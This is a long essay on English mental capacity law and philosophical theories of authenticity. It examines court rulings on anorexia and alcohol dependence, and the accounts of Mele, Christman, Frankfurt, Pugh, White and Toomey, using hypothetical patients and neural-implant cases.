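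Part of the judge's reasoning would satisfy a strict test of the four abilities. Beatrice was skeletal but had a near-delusional belief that she was overweight, which is a failure of appreciation, and the judge had evidence that her fear of gaining weight overpowered logical reasoning. But he also said that "there is nothing to put on the scales objectively in favour of starvation". This is a judgement about what can count as a reason, and it would apply equally to a woman who saw her body accurately and cared more about staying thin than about living. In C's case, Mr Justice MacDonald did not ask whether her outlook on ageing had anything objective in its favour.

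The judgments about a woman known as Patricia rely more on loss of control. In the 2023 judgment published by The National Archives, Professor Paul Robinson described her as very articulate and said she had defined capacity correctly. He thought she could conduct the court proceedings but not make decisions about her treatment. She had told him that she knew she wanted to do something but her eating disorder stopped her. In 2025, according to the Court of Protection's *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*, she still wanted to live but did not want to eat enough to stay alive, or was unable to. An assessor can find that Patricia lacks capacity because she cannot act on one of her values, without objecting to any of them.

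In anorexia cases, judges have reached the same verdict on very different evidence. Gough reports Boyle's claim that no recorded legal case has found that a person with anorexia had capacity to refuse treatment for it. In *How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019), Boyle accuses the court he studied of circular reasoning. If refusing food is a symptom of anorexia, and the symptom is proof that the patient cannot weigh information about food, then the diagnosis decides whether the patient has capacity.

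Later rulings have not refuted him. English judges have published about 17 relevant judgments on severe eating disorders since 2020, five of them about Patricia, and none found that a patient with anorexia had capacity to refuse nutrition. The nearest exception is the case of Q, a woman with bulimia. The court allowed her to refuse treatment for dangerously low potassium, although it thought her decision unwise and likely to hasten her death. In the 2020 case of AB, who was 28 and had a BMI of 9.7, the judge said that anorexia had "infected" her decision-making. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Case*, a barristers' note on that ruling, concedes that the courts' approach seems to leave people with severe and enduring anorexia unable to show capacity for any decision that touches on the illness. Cave and Tan argue in *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa in the Court of Protection* that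 capacity should depend on the decision, not the disease.

The court record is a skewed sample, however. Cases tend to reach a judge when the patient is close to death, years of treatment have failed and her clinicians are unsure what to do. Doctors can treat anorexia compulsorily under the Mental Health Act whether or not the patient has capacity, so many refusals never lead to a court ruling on capacity. Clinicians judged that most of the women in the study by Elzakkers and colleagues had full capacity. The unbroken run of court findings is therefore weak evidence about patients in clinics, though it is good evidence that a patient whose case reaches a judge has little chance of being found to have capacity.

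A finding of incapacity does not always mean forced treatment, either. Kitzinger (2024) describes two cases, one about an abortion and the other about a man on hunger strike, in which Mr Justice Hayden found that the person lacked capacity but left the decision to them because he judged this to be in their best interests. In Patricia's case, a 2023 order allowed only treatment she agreed to. Specialist units would not accept her on those terms, and in 2025 a different judge lifted the order. UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) explains that the earlier judge had made no legal error, because best interests can change with circumstances. Judges can soften a broad reading of incapacity in this way, but the patient's choice then depends on a judge's permission, which a judge can withdraw.

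### A narrower reading for alcohol

Craigie and Davies compared these cases with the law on alcohol dependence. They found only one reported case in which a court had considered alcohol dependence as a ground for incapacity, and it concerned a woman, Ms X, who also had anorexia. The judge was "entirely satisfied" that she lacked capacity to decide about her anorexia, but he accepted expert evidence that she had capacity to decide about drinking, although it could kill her. The experts said that she seemed to choose when to drink more or less, and that she took account of the calories in alcohol.

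Craigie and Davies find the point about calories puzzling. The court found that Ms X could not weigh information about food because she feared gaining weight, yet it treated the same fear as evidence that she could weigh information about drink. They suspect that the court applied two standards. In the anorexia cases, severe difficulty controlling a behaviour was enough for incapacity, even if the patient was still making choices, whereas with alcohol any sign of choice seems to have been enough for capacity. In another case, about a man with a brain injury, a medical expert testified that "Alcoholics can weigh up their decisions", and the court seems to have agreed.

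They find no good justification for treating anorexia and alcohol dependence differently. The stakes are not obviously lower with alcohol, since diseases caused directly by it killed 7,327 people in the United Kingdom in 2016. Forced treatment for alcohol dependence may not work, but there are serious doubts about forced treatment for anorexia as well. They suggest that social attitudes explain the difference, because people admire thinness, exercise and self-denial and are less sympathetic to drinkers. With so few alcohol cases to compare, this is a guess, and they acknowledge that their reading of Ms X's case is speculative. But her abilities alone do not easily explain the contrast within that judgment.

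Gough thinks the same flexibility harms other patients. People with emotionally unstable personality disorder report going to hospital with overwhelming suicidal urges, passing the standard assessment, and being refused admission on the grounds that they have capacity to decide whether to kill themselves. Many people also suspect that assessors find incapacity more often in patients from minority cultures, whose values seem alien to the assessors, but nobody has studied this properly. If this suspicion is right, the test as clinicians use it already fails some of the people value neutrality is supposed to protect.

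A defender could answer that assessors are at fault and should apply the test strictly. That would be more consistent, and it would give the 34-year-old woman who is willing to die to stay thin the right to refuse treatment. Pugh leans towards accepting this. Tarasenko-Struc concludes that no available argument justifies force-feeding patients like her, though he leaves open that a better understanding of anorexia or of capacity might supply one. Gough starts by assuming that letting such patients refuse is unacceptable. Some of the women Tan and colleagues interviewed had resisted treatment and were later glad of it, and a strict test would let some patients like them die.

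## Values judged by where they came from

A strict test of the four abilities gives any patient who reasons well the right to refuse treatment, wherever her values came from. Two women may both value thinness above survival, one because she has lived by that ideal all her adult life and the other because an illness changed her values last spring. Some writers think the second woman's value is not her own, so her refusal deserves less respect.

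Gough sorts such accounts by which aspect of a value's origin they focus on. Some concern how the value arose. Jon Elster, for example, counts an attitude as authentic only if the person reflectively chose it. Alfred Mele requires just that the person was not compelled to have it. John Christman's account instead concerns what the person would think of the origin if she knew about it. These three are general theories of autonomy, whereas the proposal closest to clinical practice covers only values produced by a mental disorder.

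### Pathological values

The argument for discounting what Tan and colleagues called pathological values has five steps:

1. The disorder caused the patient's value.
2. The value will fade if the disorder does.
3. A value that comes and goes with a disorder is not the person's own.
4. A decision that rests on such a value is not her own decision.
5. Capacity requires that a decision be the person's own, so she may lack capacity even though she understands, appreciates and reasons.

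Many clinicians seem to discount values that they think come from an illness, whether or not that is sound. In the questionnaire survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, psychiatrists considered a patient with anorexia who was intellectually able to understand the risks. About 72 per cent agreed, at least slightly, that having anorexia meant her competence to refuse treatment was "almost certainly compromised", and 23 per cent disagreed. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) asked 223 physicians who treat eating disorders about such patients more generally. Only 23 per cent in Japan, 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States thought that patients with anorexia lacked the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Those who thought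 so placed significantly more emphasis on the patient's "psychopathological values".

Harcarik and colleagues object that a clinician who denies capacity because of what a patient values violates value neutrality. A defender can reply that the argument concerns what caused the value, not its content. Tarasenko-Struc gives the example of a man so devoted to football that he would rather die than lose a foot. His devotion would not count against his capacity, because no disorder produced it. This reply works only if clinicians can identify a value's cause without relying on whether they approve of the value.

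#### Whether the disorder caused the value

Gough points out that many people with anorexia chose to lose weight before they became ill, so the disorder cannot have originally caused the desire. The desire later came to play a larger part in their lives, and people usually begin to speak of a disorder once the desire is out of control.

A supporter could say that the pathological part is the extra importance a person now gives to a value. Suppose a woman once gave thinness a weight of 0.2 and her health 0.8, and now gives them 0.7 and 0.3. An assessor could discount the extra 0.5 and ask what she would choose with her old priorities. But section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires something very close to this when someone decides for a person already found to lack capacity. The assessor would be reconstructing the woman's former values to decide whether she may act on her present ones.

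Attributing a value to a disorder can also be circular. Clinicians diagnose anorexia partly from a patient's intense fear of gaining weight and the importance she attaches to her shape. If valuing thinness above health is among the signs that led them to the diagnosis, then saying that the disorder produced the value describes the same thing again without identifying a cause. The case of the man whose sexual interest in children came and went with a brain tumour is different, because a surgeon could find the tumour without knowing anything about his desires.

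Gough reports a remark by Tony Hope suggesting that at least some supporters adopted the proposal as a last resort, because they doubted that anyone could explain what was wrong with the values themselves without circular reasoning. Judging values by their cause avoids that problem only if researchers can identify the disorder independently of the values. They might do so by showing that starvation changes what people care about and that feeding them reverses the change. But this would be a finding about starvation, and it would not cover a patient who valued thinness in the same way before she lost any weight.

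Assessments of capacity can also be circular, as Boyle complained of the court he studied. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes an observer who was surprised at how hard psychiatrists found it to show that a patient called Pam lacked capacity, when Pam put her own case so eloquently. The article replies that the illness severely affects thinking about food and weight but leaves other thinking, such as about money, relatively intact. An assessor can look for this pattern in Pam herself, which partly answers the charge of circularity. But the pattern is better evidence of a localised problem than of where her values came from, since healthy people can also be single-minded about one thing.

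#### Whether the value fades with the disorder

The second step protects some people whom the first alone would catch. A man might spend three months in hospital with severe depression and come out caring much less about promotion and much more about the brother who visited him every day. His illness caused the change. Five years later he is well, still puts his brother first, and thinks his old priorities were foolish. Few people would call this value inauthentic, and someone who accepts the concept of pathological values need not either, because the value outlasted the disorder.

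Nobody could have known that while he was ill. A doctor deciding whether to respect a refusal can only predict whether the value behind it would fade, and she may have to treat the patient to find out. If fading is the sign of a pathological value, a patient may keep the right to refuse treatment because their illness never responds to it. Hermann and colleagues cite an author who regards mood-driven preferences as a problem for capacity but concedes that in chronic depression they can become so much a part of someone's identity that they are hard to call inauthentic.

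Fading can also mislead in the other direction, because a treatment can remove a value that was not pathological. Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, imagine a skilled pianist, Victor, who has long used music to cope with bipolar disorder. He agrees to an implant that steadies his emotions and controls his illness but unexpectedly dulls his passion for music. A simple version of the second step would count that passion as a symptom, because it faded when the disorder was controlled. But the implant may have suppressed the passion directly. Even if it did not, a man can come to love something because it helps him live with an illness, without that love being a symptom of it.

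#### Whether a value with an unchosen origin can be one's own

The third step needs a principle that distinguishes disorders from the other sources of values people didn't choose. Parents and schools teach children what to admire before they can question it. Gough considers the defence that a young woman never really chose her wish to be thin, because she formed it in a society that prizes thinness and reprimands girls who aren't thin. If that makes her wish inauthentic, then religious feeling, much of morality and most ideas about a good life are inauthentic too.

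One possible difference between upbringing and disease is that a child learns values through abilities she can later use to examine them. She hears reasons, notices when her parents break their own rules, and may give up their religion as an adult. When a tumour changes someone's values, she has no such reasons to examine. If that is why disease matters, the objection is to how the disease changed the person's values, and it could also apply when someone else changes a healthy person's values in the same way.

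The fourth step may not hold when a refusal rests on several values. A patient may refuse a hospital bed because she would gain weight there and also because her last admission was humiliating. If the humiliation alone would have led her to refuse, the refusal may be her own even if her concern about weight is pathological.

### Ann and Beth

Mele describes two philosophers. Ann is very productive and devoted to her work, while Beth is unproductive and also cares about other things. Brainwashers secretly remove the values that compete with philosophy in Beth's life and install copies of Ann's values. When Beth thinks critically about her new passion for philosophy, she embraces it.

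Ann and Beth now have the same values and can reflect on them equally well. If a doctor offered each of them an operation, both would do well on the MacCAT-T. Yet Ann's devotion seems to be her own in a way that Beth's is not. Nothing in their present psychology explains this difference, so it must lie in how they acquired their values.

By a value Mele means something a person is motivated towards and also believes to be good. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, he says in effect that a person is compelled to have a value if four things are true of her:

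- She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her own mental life.
- She cannot shed it, meaning roughly that over the period in question she can neither get rid of it nor weaken it significantly.
- She did not carry out or arrange the bypassing herself.
- She has, and had, no other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, apart from unsheddable ones that the same sort of bypassing produced.

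All four are true of Beth. The third would be false if she had hired the brainwashers to cure her laziness, and the fourth would be false if she had always wished she were more like Ann.

The man in the invented drug trial is harder to classify. He agreed to the treatment that changed his priorities, but that counts as arranging the change only if he knew it might happen. He also cared about helping research before the trial, though less than he does now, so an older attitude supports his new priority. Mele's four conditions concern whether someone was compelled to have a value, and the man already had this one before the treatment.

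Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, gives a narrower condition, about blame and credit, that does mention a value's strength. A person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and he was responsible for having those values. Manipulators then suddenly and radically changed them without his consent, which made the action attractive. As a result, he either could not do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could not, or could do otherwise only because of newly implanted values radically unlike his old ones in content or strength. Mele's usual example is an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so and wakes one morning with a ruthless killer's values.

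Mele phrases the condition negatively, so a person must lack a certain kind of history but need not have a good one. He supports this with an imaginary being, Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs and values in place and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, Mele thinks, she could be responsible for the first thing she does. The negative form has a practical advantage for capacity because it matches the legal presumption that an adult has capacity. An assessor would look for a disqualifying event in a patient's past instead of making every patient prove that she acquired her values properly.

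The 2025 condition can also distinguish Beth from a small child. The child has no long-standing system of values for which she is responsible, so her parents cannot overturn one by teaching her theirs. But this makes the condition much less useful for anorexia, which often begins in adolescence. Many of the women in the larger interview study were still teenagers, too young to have built the settled character that Mele's condition presupposes. For the same reason, the condition will usually not apply to an illness that starts at 13.

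Another of Mele's examples counts against treating every implanted attitude as a threat. Phil, a kind man, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the opposite belief. In the morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would feel that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed. Phil would have helped anyway, whereas the kind woman would never have killed anyone.

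None of this settles whether Beth has capacity. We may hesitate to blame Beth, now a killer, for what she does and still think she is entitled to refuse an operation on her own knee. Pugh accepts that Beth is autonomous despite her history. Mele also notes that some readers may think the brainwashers have replaced Beth with another person, in which case the question becomes who she is rather than whose values she holds.

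### Whether the person would disown the value

Christman first proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person would not have resisted the process that gave it to her. A simple counterexample is a woman who hates the way her father forced her to practise the violin, and would have stopped him if she could, but who now loves playing and endorses that desire.

His revised test, which Gough sets out, has three parts. The person imagines reflecting on the value at length and in varied circumstances, with an adequate account of how she acquired it. She must not feel alienated from it. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life, given the practical identity she has kept over time. Finally, nothing may distort her reflection.

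The violinist passes this test, and so does a man who learns that he is a Methodist only because his grandmother was one, thinks it over and keeps going to chapel. Unlike Elster's requirement of choice, the test does not make most people's values inauthentic. It can also give different results for patients with the same illness. The women who told Tan and colleagues that their real self was in conflict with their anorexia would presumably disown its demands on reflection, while those who saw it as part of who they were might not.

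Beth's case is a problem for Christman's account. If a journalist told her about the brainwashing, she might be horrified, or she might say that she is sorry about the method but would not go back. Thorough brainwashers would have made sure of the second answer. Christman would then have to say that the brainwashing distorts her reflection. But the brainwashers removed her competing values, so it is not clear which of her attitudes are undistorted and can be used to judge the rest.

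Gough notes that people with anorexia often still endorse the wish to lose weight after clinicians have made them think hard about it, its history and the expert evidence. A follower of Christman can accept that the wish is authentic or say that the illness distorts their reflection. The second answer needs an account of distortion that does not assume that anyone who still wants to be thin is reflecting badly.

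Christman's revision also makes the origin of a value matter much less. If the violinist considers the full history of her value, however alarming, and still accepts the value, that history no longer counts against its authenticity. A value with an innocent origin can still fail his test.

### An alien cause and a change of character

Ahlin Marceta wants a test that clinicians could use on real patients. He starts from the idea that a desire is inauthentic if the person would disapprove of having it after critical and informed reflection. Since nobody can observe this reflection, he looks for outward signs of what its result would be. He proposes two signs and thinks neither is enough alone.

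His first sign of an inauthentic desire is deviation, meaning that the desire does not fit how the person's identity has developed and is now sustained. He imagines Anna, a professional ballet dancer who loves dancing above everything and who, after an injury, refuses a minor treatment that would let her dance again. Her refusal is very surprising, but nobody knows the reason for it, so nobody is entitled to call the desire behind it inauthentic. Small departures do not count as inauthentic either, and Anna may authentically want a beer the night before a show.

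His second sign is an alien cause, one that is not normal for the person given her physical and mental make-up. This is also insufficient. If a man who has always been addicted to sugar develops a brain tumour that makes him crave sweets, the cause is alien but the craving is typical of him.

The man with the orbitofrontal tumour shows both signs, and so does the 90-year-old woman with untreated syphilis. Ahlin Marceta thinks it would be wrong to call her desires inauthentic, because she was glad of them. He therefore limits the test to people whose medical condition may influence their decisions in ways that hurt themselves or others. Within that group, a desire is more open to being called inauthentic the more alien its cause and the further it departs from the person's practical identity.

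He adds a fourth condition to Beauchamp and Childress's account of autonomous choice, which is that the person acts from authentic desires. Under his proposal, assessors presume that this condition is met until they have reason to think otherwise. He also distinguishes whether a desire is inauthentic from whether the evidence justifies saying so.

The argument depends heavily on the restriction to harm. The evidence is similar for the 90-year-old woman and the tumour patient, since both had a known disease and a sudden change. If doctors may call his desires inauthentic but not hers, the reason must be something other than where the desires came from or how far they departed from the past. Ahlin Marceta could reply that harm affects only whether an outsider is justified in judging, and that nobody should be investigating a cheerful old woman. That is sensible advice to doctors, but it does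 not show that the harmful desire is any less the person's own.

His starting point suggests a better explanation of the contrast. The old woman approved of her new desires, while the tumour patient knew that what he was doing was wrong. If inauthentic desires are those a person would reject on reflection, this difference distinguishes the two cases without any mention of harm. But the same explanation would count the wish to be thin as authentic in a patient with anorexia who endorses it, and the test is meant to cover such patients. The restriction to harm allows the test to cover them, but it also brings a judgement about outcomes into a test of origins.

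Deviation from a patient's usual self also becomes a weaker sign with time, and many patients with anorexia have been ill for years. A woman who fell ill at 15 and is now 27 has had anorexia for her whole adult life, so a clinician who compares her refusal with how she usually thinks, behaves and lives will find no deviation. The clinician could compare it with what she was like at 14, but few people would want their capacity judged against their priorities at that age.

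### Judging the process by which an implant changes someone

Some of these questions are easier to answer for brain implants, because someone designed the device, the patient usually agreed to it, and doctors can often turn it down. Kiener and Douglas propose judging an implant's effect on autonomy under four headings: transparency, rationality, irresistibility and consent kinetics (TRICK). By autonomy they mean mainly exercising the capacity to make and carry out decisions in line with one's own values, beliefs and preferences. They take the first three headings from the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, as when a cafeteria puts the salads at the front. Their examples all use imaginary patients, and each of the first three headings needs qualifying.

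Transparency means that the patient can know what the device is doing. Maria, a journalist with severe epilepsy, has an implant that detects an approaching seizure and sends electrical pulses to prevent it. An app tells her about each intervention and lets her refuse it, which gives her more control over her life. But Maya finds the warnings almost as disabling as the seizures and, after long discussions with her doctors, chooses a setting that intervenes without telling her. Daniel, who can adjust his own device, finds a setting that makes him feel profoundly calm and turns it up until pursuing that feeling begins to dominate his life. Kiener and Douglas conclude that a patient should know in general that the device is there and what it is for. She needs to know about each intervention only if that knowledge helps her, and doctors may delay some details if they disclose them later.

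Under rationality, they consider whether the implant leaves a person able to respond to reasons and see his situation accurately. Robert has bipolar disorder and an implant that damps extreme emotions. He is offered a stressful job far from his family, friends and therapist. Whenever he starts to feel anxious about it, the device calms him, so he becomes indifferent to the risks, takes the job and suffers for it. Taylor uses the same kind of device to mute his emotions for a time after a trauma, which lets him take part in therapy. He too is less rational for a while, but the loss serves his autonomy in the longer run.

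An influence that is hard to resist is a warning sign, though an imperfect one. Alex, a student with epilepsy, has a device that makes him feel tired when he needs to stop studying to avoid a seizure. The urge to rest is hard to resist, but it keeps him to a goal he already has. Beth does badly on two of these three criteria. Her rationality is intact, but she does not know that anyone interfered with her and cannot resist the effects.

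Kiener and Douglas use the term "consent kinetics" for the way an implant's effects can alter the consent that is supposed to authorise treatment. In one continuation of Victor's story, the implant begins to affect his dexterity. Other treatments would preserve his playing, but he no longer cares about music and agrees to continue with the implant. In another, the implant doesn't affect his dexterity, but he stops taking a separate drug that controls a hand tremor because he no longer cares about having a pianist's hands. Kiener and Douglas assume that he passes current capacity tests in both cases, but they think it would be reckless for his doctors simply to accept either decision, because it is not clear that his indifference to music expresses his autonomy. They say that continued consent requires attention to a person's values "and how they came about".

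The man in the drug trial fits this description because the treatment changed his mind about continuing it. His agreement is poor evidence that the trial is good for him by his own standards, since he would have agreed even if it were not.

Kiener and Douglas recommend especially high requirements for such a patient's continued consent, several conversations over time, and perhaps weakening or pausing the implant while he decides. They do not conclude that he lacks capacity. His doctors could also ask him before the operation how he wants them to handle his later consent. This approach gives a value's origin less weight than the argument about pathological values does, because a suspicious history leads to more care over the patient's decision rather than to someone else making it.

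Pausing the implant does not show which state's preferences should prevail. If Victor wants to save his playing while the device is off and does not care while it is on, his doctors have learned that the device causes the difference, but not that the man with untreated bipolar disorder is the real Victor. The best reasons for listening to him with the device off are that he gave his original consent in that state, and that values the device produced should not be used to justify its effects.

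The recommendation is also harder to follow when the patient wants to stop treatment. Kiener and Douglas are inclined to say that doctors should withdraw a treatment like the tremor drug only after several discussions. But if Victor has capacity, English law does not let his doctors keep treating him against his will during those discussions. They can press him to think again and offer him support, and Kiener and Douglas accept that the doctors may be unable to do more.

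## Values judged by their fit with the rest of the person

Victor's doctors can blame the implant for his indifference to music because they put it in. Most clinicians know far less about how a patient came to care about something. They can more easily learn what else she cares about and how she has lived. Several philosophers and lawyers would call a decision her own if it fits with the rest of her values and her life. Some compare the decision with what she wants and believes when she makes it. Others compare it with the values she has held for years, or with the story of her life.

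### Fit with what the person wants now

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. An addict who craves a drug has a first-order desire. If he also wishes that he did not crave it, he has a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular first-order desire would lead to action. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving, to know what it is like, without wanting to act on it, and she would then have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

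Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his craving and wants to act instead on his desire to stay off the drug. If he gives in to the craving, he does not take the drug of his own free will. Another addict is content with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded, so his drug-taking is his own. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but many writers have since turned his idea into a test of authenticity. Gough summarises the test as saying that a desire to take drugs is inauthentic if the person does not also want to have that desire.

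Critics asked why second-order desires should determine which desires are truly a person's own. A woman may disapprove of her ambition only because her father sneered at ambitious women, and then the ambition seems more truly hers than the disapproval. Frankfurt could require a third-order desire that endorses the second-order one, but that desire would need endorsement too, and so on without end. If the series stops, it stops at a desire she has not endorsed.

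Pugh requires coherence among a person's attitudes instead of a hierarchy. On his account, as Gough sets it out, a person acts autonomously on a desire if she prefers to be moved by it and this preference coheres with her other preferences and with what she accepts as true at the time. Preferences here express a view about what is worth doing. Suppose a farmer puts off a hip operation until her ewes have lambed. She wants her concern for the flock to outweigh her pain, because she thinks a farmer owes her animals care and knows that nobody else can do the work. These attitudes support one another, and none has to rank above the rest. Pugh thinks they can represent her because together they make up her character.

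Pugh also requires people to hold their beliefs rationally, including their beliefs about what is valuable. A severely depressed woman may endorse her wish to die because she believes that her life is worthless. If she can give no reason for this belief, and evidence that other people care about her does not change her mind, Pugh treats the belief as something like a delusion and denies that her decision is autonomous. But he does not require people to choose what they think best. A man who thinks it would be slightly better to see more of his family can still autonomously choose a career in medicine instead, because he has good enough reasons for it.

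### Fit with the person over time

Buchanan and Brock require a person's values to be stable, and stable values can explain a choice that seems strange. In 1991 Brock considered a Christian Scientist who refuses surgery. The man's values are very unusual, but if they have had "a central and enduring place in his life plan", they explain the refusal, and it is not evidence that he lacks decision-making capacity. White (2017) quotes this passage with approval in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* and offers a fuller theory.

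White adopts what she calls a Lockean view of the self, after the philosopher John Locke. A self is a set of overlapping, lasting values, beliefs and desires, and a decision is authentic if it reflects them or coheres with them. She thinks this avoids both problems with Frankfurt's account. On this view, lasting values have authority because they are the self, and it makes no sense to ask whether the self is authentic to itself. The second answer may be too quick, because a woman who has despised herself for thirty years because her husband taught her to has very stable values, and many people would still ask whether they are her own.

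In *There's More to Decision-Making Capacity than Cognitive Function*, the American law professor Toomey (2021) proposes a legal rule of "narrative capacity" for contracts, property and marriage as well as medicine. The law would recognise any decision that follows from the story of a person's life so far, and would not recognise one without a narrative cause. He defines a story as an intelligible and coherent chain of causes that involves the person's intentions and connects by theme with her past and future.

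Toomey argues that present law applies the wrong test. It tests whether someone has enough cognitive ability, which bears on whether she is a person at all, but someone who sells a house must also be the same person who came to own it. He therefore calls disposing of property an "identity-dependent right". He would keep a cognitive test only for people so impaired that they may no longer be persons. Under this rule, a woman with moderate dementia could leave her cottage to the neighbour who has cooked for her for ten years, even if she could no longer list what she owned.

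The argument from property does not carry over easily to medicine, because a patient's right to refuse an operation does not depend on her past actions in the way a seller's right depends on an earlier purchase. A man with total amnesia cannot connect himself to any past, but he surely has the right to refuse a knee operation if he understands what it involves.

Toomey also appeals to what ordinary people think. In a small study of older people, Toomey (2021) found that participants wanted to lose the legal power to decide only when dementia had advanced so far that they would no longer be the same person. They understood being the same person as a matter of narrative continuity. Some wanted to keep control of intimate decisions for longer than others. In *New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making*, Toomey finds support in a larger experiment by Brian Earp and colleagues. Participants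 read about Robin, who had signed a directive refusing medical treatment if she ever lost capacity. She now has dementia, seems happy, and has an easily treatable disease that will kill her if left untreated. Participants who thought Robin was still her true self generally wanted her treated. Those who thought she was not were divided, and deferred to the directive more often.

Toomey infers that if Robin is still herself, we can presume that she has changed her mind. This is a difficulty for White, since Robin's earlier refusal may express her lasting values better than her present contentment does. The participants who were most confident that Robin was still herself were also the most willing to set aside her earlier instructions. But participants' answers about Robin's true self depended on whether she had signed a directive or they had only read about her lifelong values, although signing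 a form would not change who she later became. So some of them may have first decided what the doctors should do and then described Robin to match.

### How fit protects unusual choices

White defends authenticity mainly because it protects patients who disagree with their doctors. Clinicians seldom question the capacity of someone who accepts their advice. She cites the bioethicists Gert, Culver and Clouser, who say that assessors commonly treat a seriously irrational decision as proof that the patient did not understand or appreciate its consequences. The same patient may then be judged to have capacity if she consents but not if she refuses. White denies that there is any objective standard for criticising a person's goals. An assessor who calls them unreasonable is relying on her own opinion or a widely shared one, so a test of reasonableness will favour the majority when a patient's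 life depends on the answer.

An assessor can also check how well a belief fits the rest of the person. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp require a patient's relevant beliefs to be justified by the evidence, and White uses two of their imaginary patients. One refuses a blood transfusion because he believes he would burn in hell if he accepted it. The other knows that half of all patients like him die in surgery but is sure that he will survive because he is a fighter. Faden and Beauchamp call both beliefs contestable and do not say whether either undermines autonomy. White thinks the patients' lasting values distinguish the two cases. The first patient has built his life around his belief, and refusing blood serves his own goals. The second wants to live, and he could die if he is wrong about the odds.

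The distinction is not entirely clear, because the belief about hell is also a prediction about what would happen after the transfusion. If the second patient has believed for forty years that he always beats the odds, his belief is as lasting as the first man's faith. White must either protect it too or say that beliefs about medical risk can never form part of the self. She could defend the second answer, but then how long someone has held a belief would no longer decide whether an assessor may question it.

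Grisso and Appelbaum suggest that when a patient refuses treatment on religious grounds, an assessor can ask whether the belief predates the treatment decision and whether the patient has acted on it before. They also think it may matter whether other people share the belief. White would drop this last question because a patient who is alone in his faith would lose protection for having unpopular values.

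Frankfurt and Pugh protect eccentric people differently. They set no limits on what a person may value, so the man who would rather die than lose a foot and give up football does well on their accounts if he endorses his devotion to the game and it fits with the rest of what he wants. He need not show that he has felt this way for long.

Faden and Beauchamp reject an authenticity condition because they think it would take choices away from people. Someone may deliberately act out of character and still deserve respect, and some choices, such as which washing powder to buy, may have nothing to do with lasting values. White replies that assessors should consider authenticity only when the stakes are high and they doubt the patient's decision, and that they should use it to interpret understanding and appreciation rather than as an extra condition.

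Her reply works if fit can only count in the patient's favour. An assessor would then be reassured by a match with long-held values, and would respond to a mismatch by going back to the ordinary questions. But White also says that appealing to lasting values will disqualify some patients with anorexia, whose wishes conflict with the rest of what they care about. Once a mismatch can count against a patient, Faden and Beauchamp's objection applies again to the decisions that matter most, because people are especially likely to surprise their families when they are seriously ill.

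### Replacing everything at once

Suppose a head injury gives a thrifty teacher a strong desire to spend his savings on sports cars. If he is still thrifty and still wants to leave the money to his children, he will hate the desire, and neither Frankfurt nor Pugh would call it authentic. If the injury has also destroyed his thrift and his concern about the inheritance, he will welcome the desire, and it will fit with everything else he wants. He therefore does better on these tests when the injury has changed more of him. Brainwashers gave Beth a complete set of another philosopher's values, and she does as well on the tests as anyone.

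Checking how well a person's values fit together at a single moment can therefore reveal a partial change that leaves her in conflict with herself, as it would for the women who felt at war with their anorexia, but not a change that leaves no conflict. Gough argues that an illness can also produce harmony, when one dominating desire leads a person to revise whatever opposes it.

Pugh says that a change of character must be gradual to be compatible with autonomy, and that replacing a person's whole character at once would break the continuity of their identity. But an assessor could detect such a break only if she knew what the person was like before.

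### The convert and the widow

An assessor who does know the past can make the opposite mistake. An accountant who grew up without religion might join the Jehovah's Witnesses at 52, after a year of study, and refuse a blood transfusion three months after his baptism. His refusal fits his new faith but conflicts with how he lived for five decades. If his wife has been a Witness since childhood and refuses blood for the same reasons, White's test protects her refusal much more securely than his. Yet freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and the accountant has thought about his faith more recently, and perhaps harder, than she has.

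Suppose a surgeon has always put her work first. Within a few weeks of her husband's death, she turns down an operation on her hand that would let her return to the operating theatre, because she would rather spend the time with her grandchildren. Like Ahlin Marceta's dancer, she refuses a treatment that would restore the work she loved, but in her case everyone knows the reason for the refusal.

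White could reply that the surgeon's values have not really changed, because the surgeon has always loved her grandchildren and grief has only altered how much weight she gives them. The man in the hypothetical drug trial could say the same, since he cared about helping research before the treatment made staying as he is matter less to him. If White requires only that the values predate the change, she must accept his new choice as well as the surgeon's, but if the weights must also predate it, neither choice passes.

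Toomey's rule does better here. An assessor can follow the story that leads from a year of study to the accountant's refusal, and from a death to the surgeon's. No such story explains the new priorities of the man in the trial, because they came from a treatment that acted on his brain and not from anything that happened in his life. But this advantage depends on who judges whether a story is intelligible. If the accountant had converted in one afternoon after hearing a voice on a train, other believers might see a clear cause and a sceptical psychiatrist might see none. The opinions that White wanted to keep out would then affect which stories count as intelligible. Stories are also easy to find. The competitive woman who took pride in being the thinnest person in the room could describe her anorexia as a continuation of a life of discipline and achievement.

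White's test also has the odd result that altered values become authentic if they last. She accepts that anorexic desires become part of the self if patients identify with them and the desires last long enough, and that a refusal based on them is then authentic. The man in the trial would fail her test in the first month and pass it some years later, even though his values had not changed in between.

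White considers several ways to avoid this conclusion about anorexia and depression. Abraham Rudnick suggested comparing a depressed patient's preferences with those she had on the same subject when she was well. This could rule out ordinary changes of mind and would miss ingrained depression. Paul Benson's idea is to require people to have a sense of their own worth as decision-makers. White finds this more promising, because some of Tan and colleagues' patients thought it would not matter if they died, but she expects some dangerous refusals would still pass.

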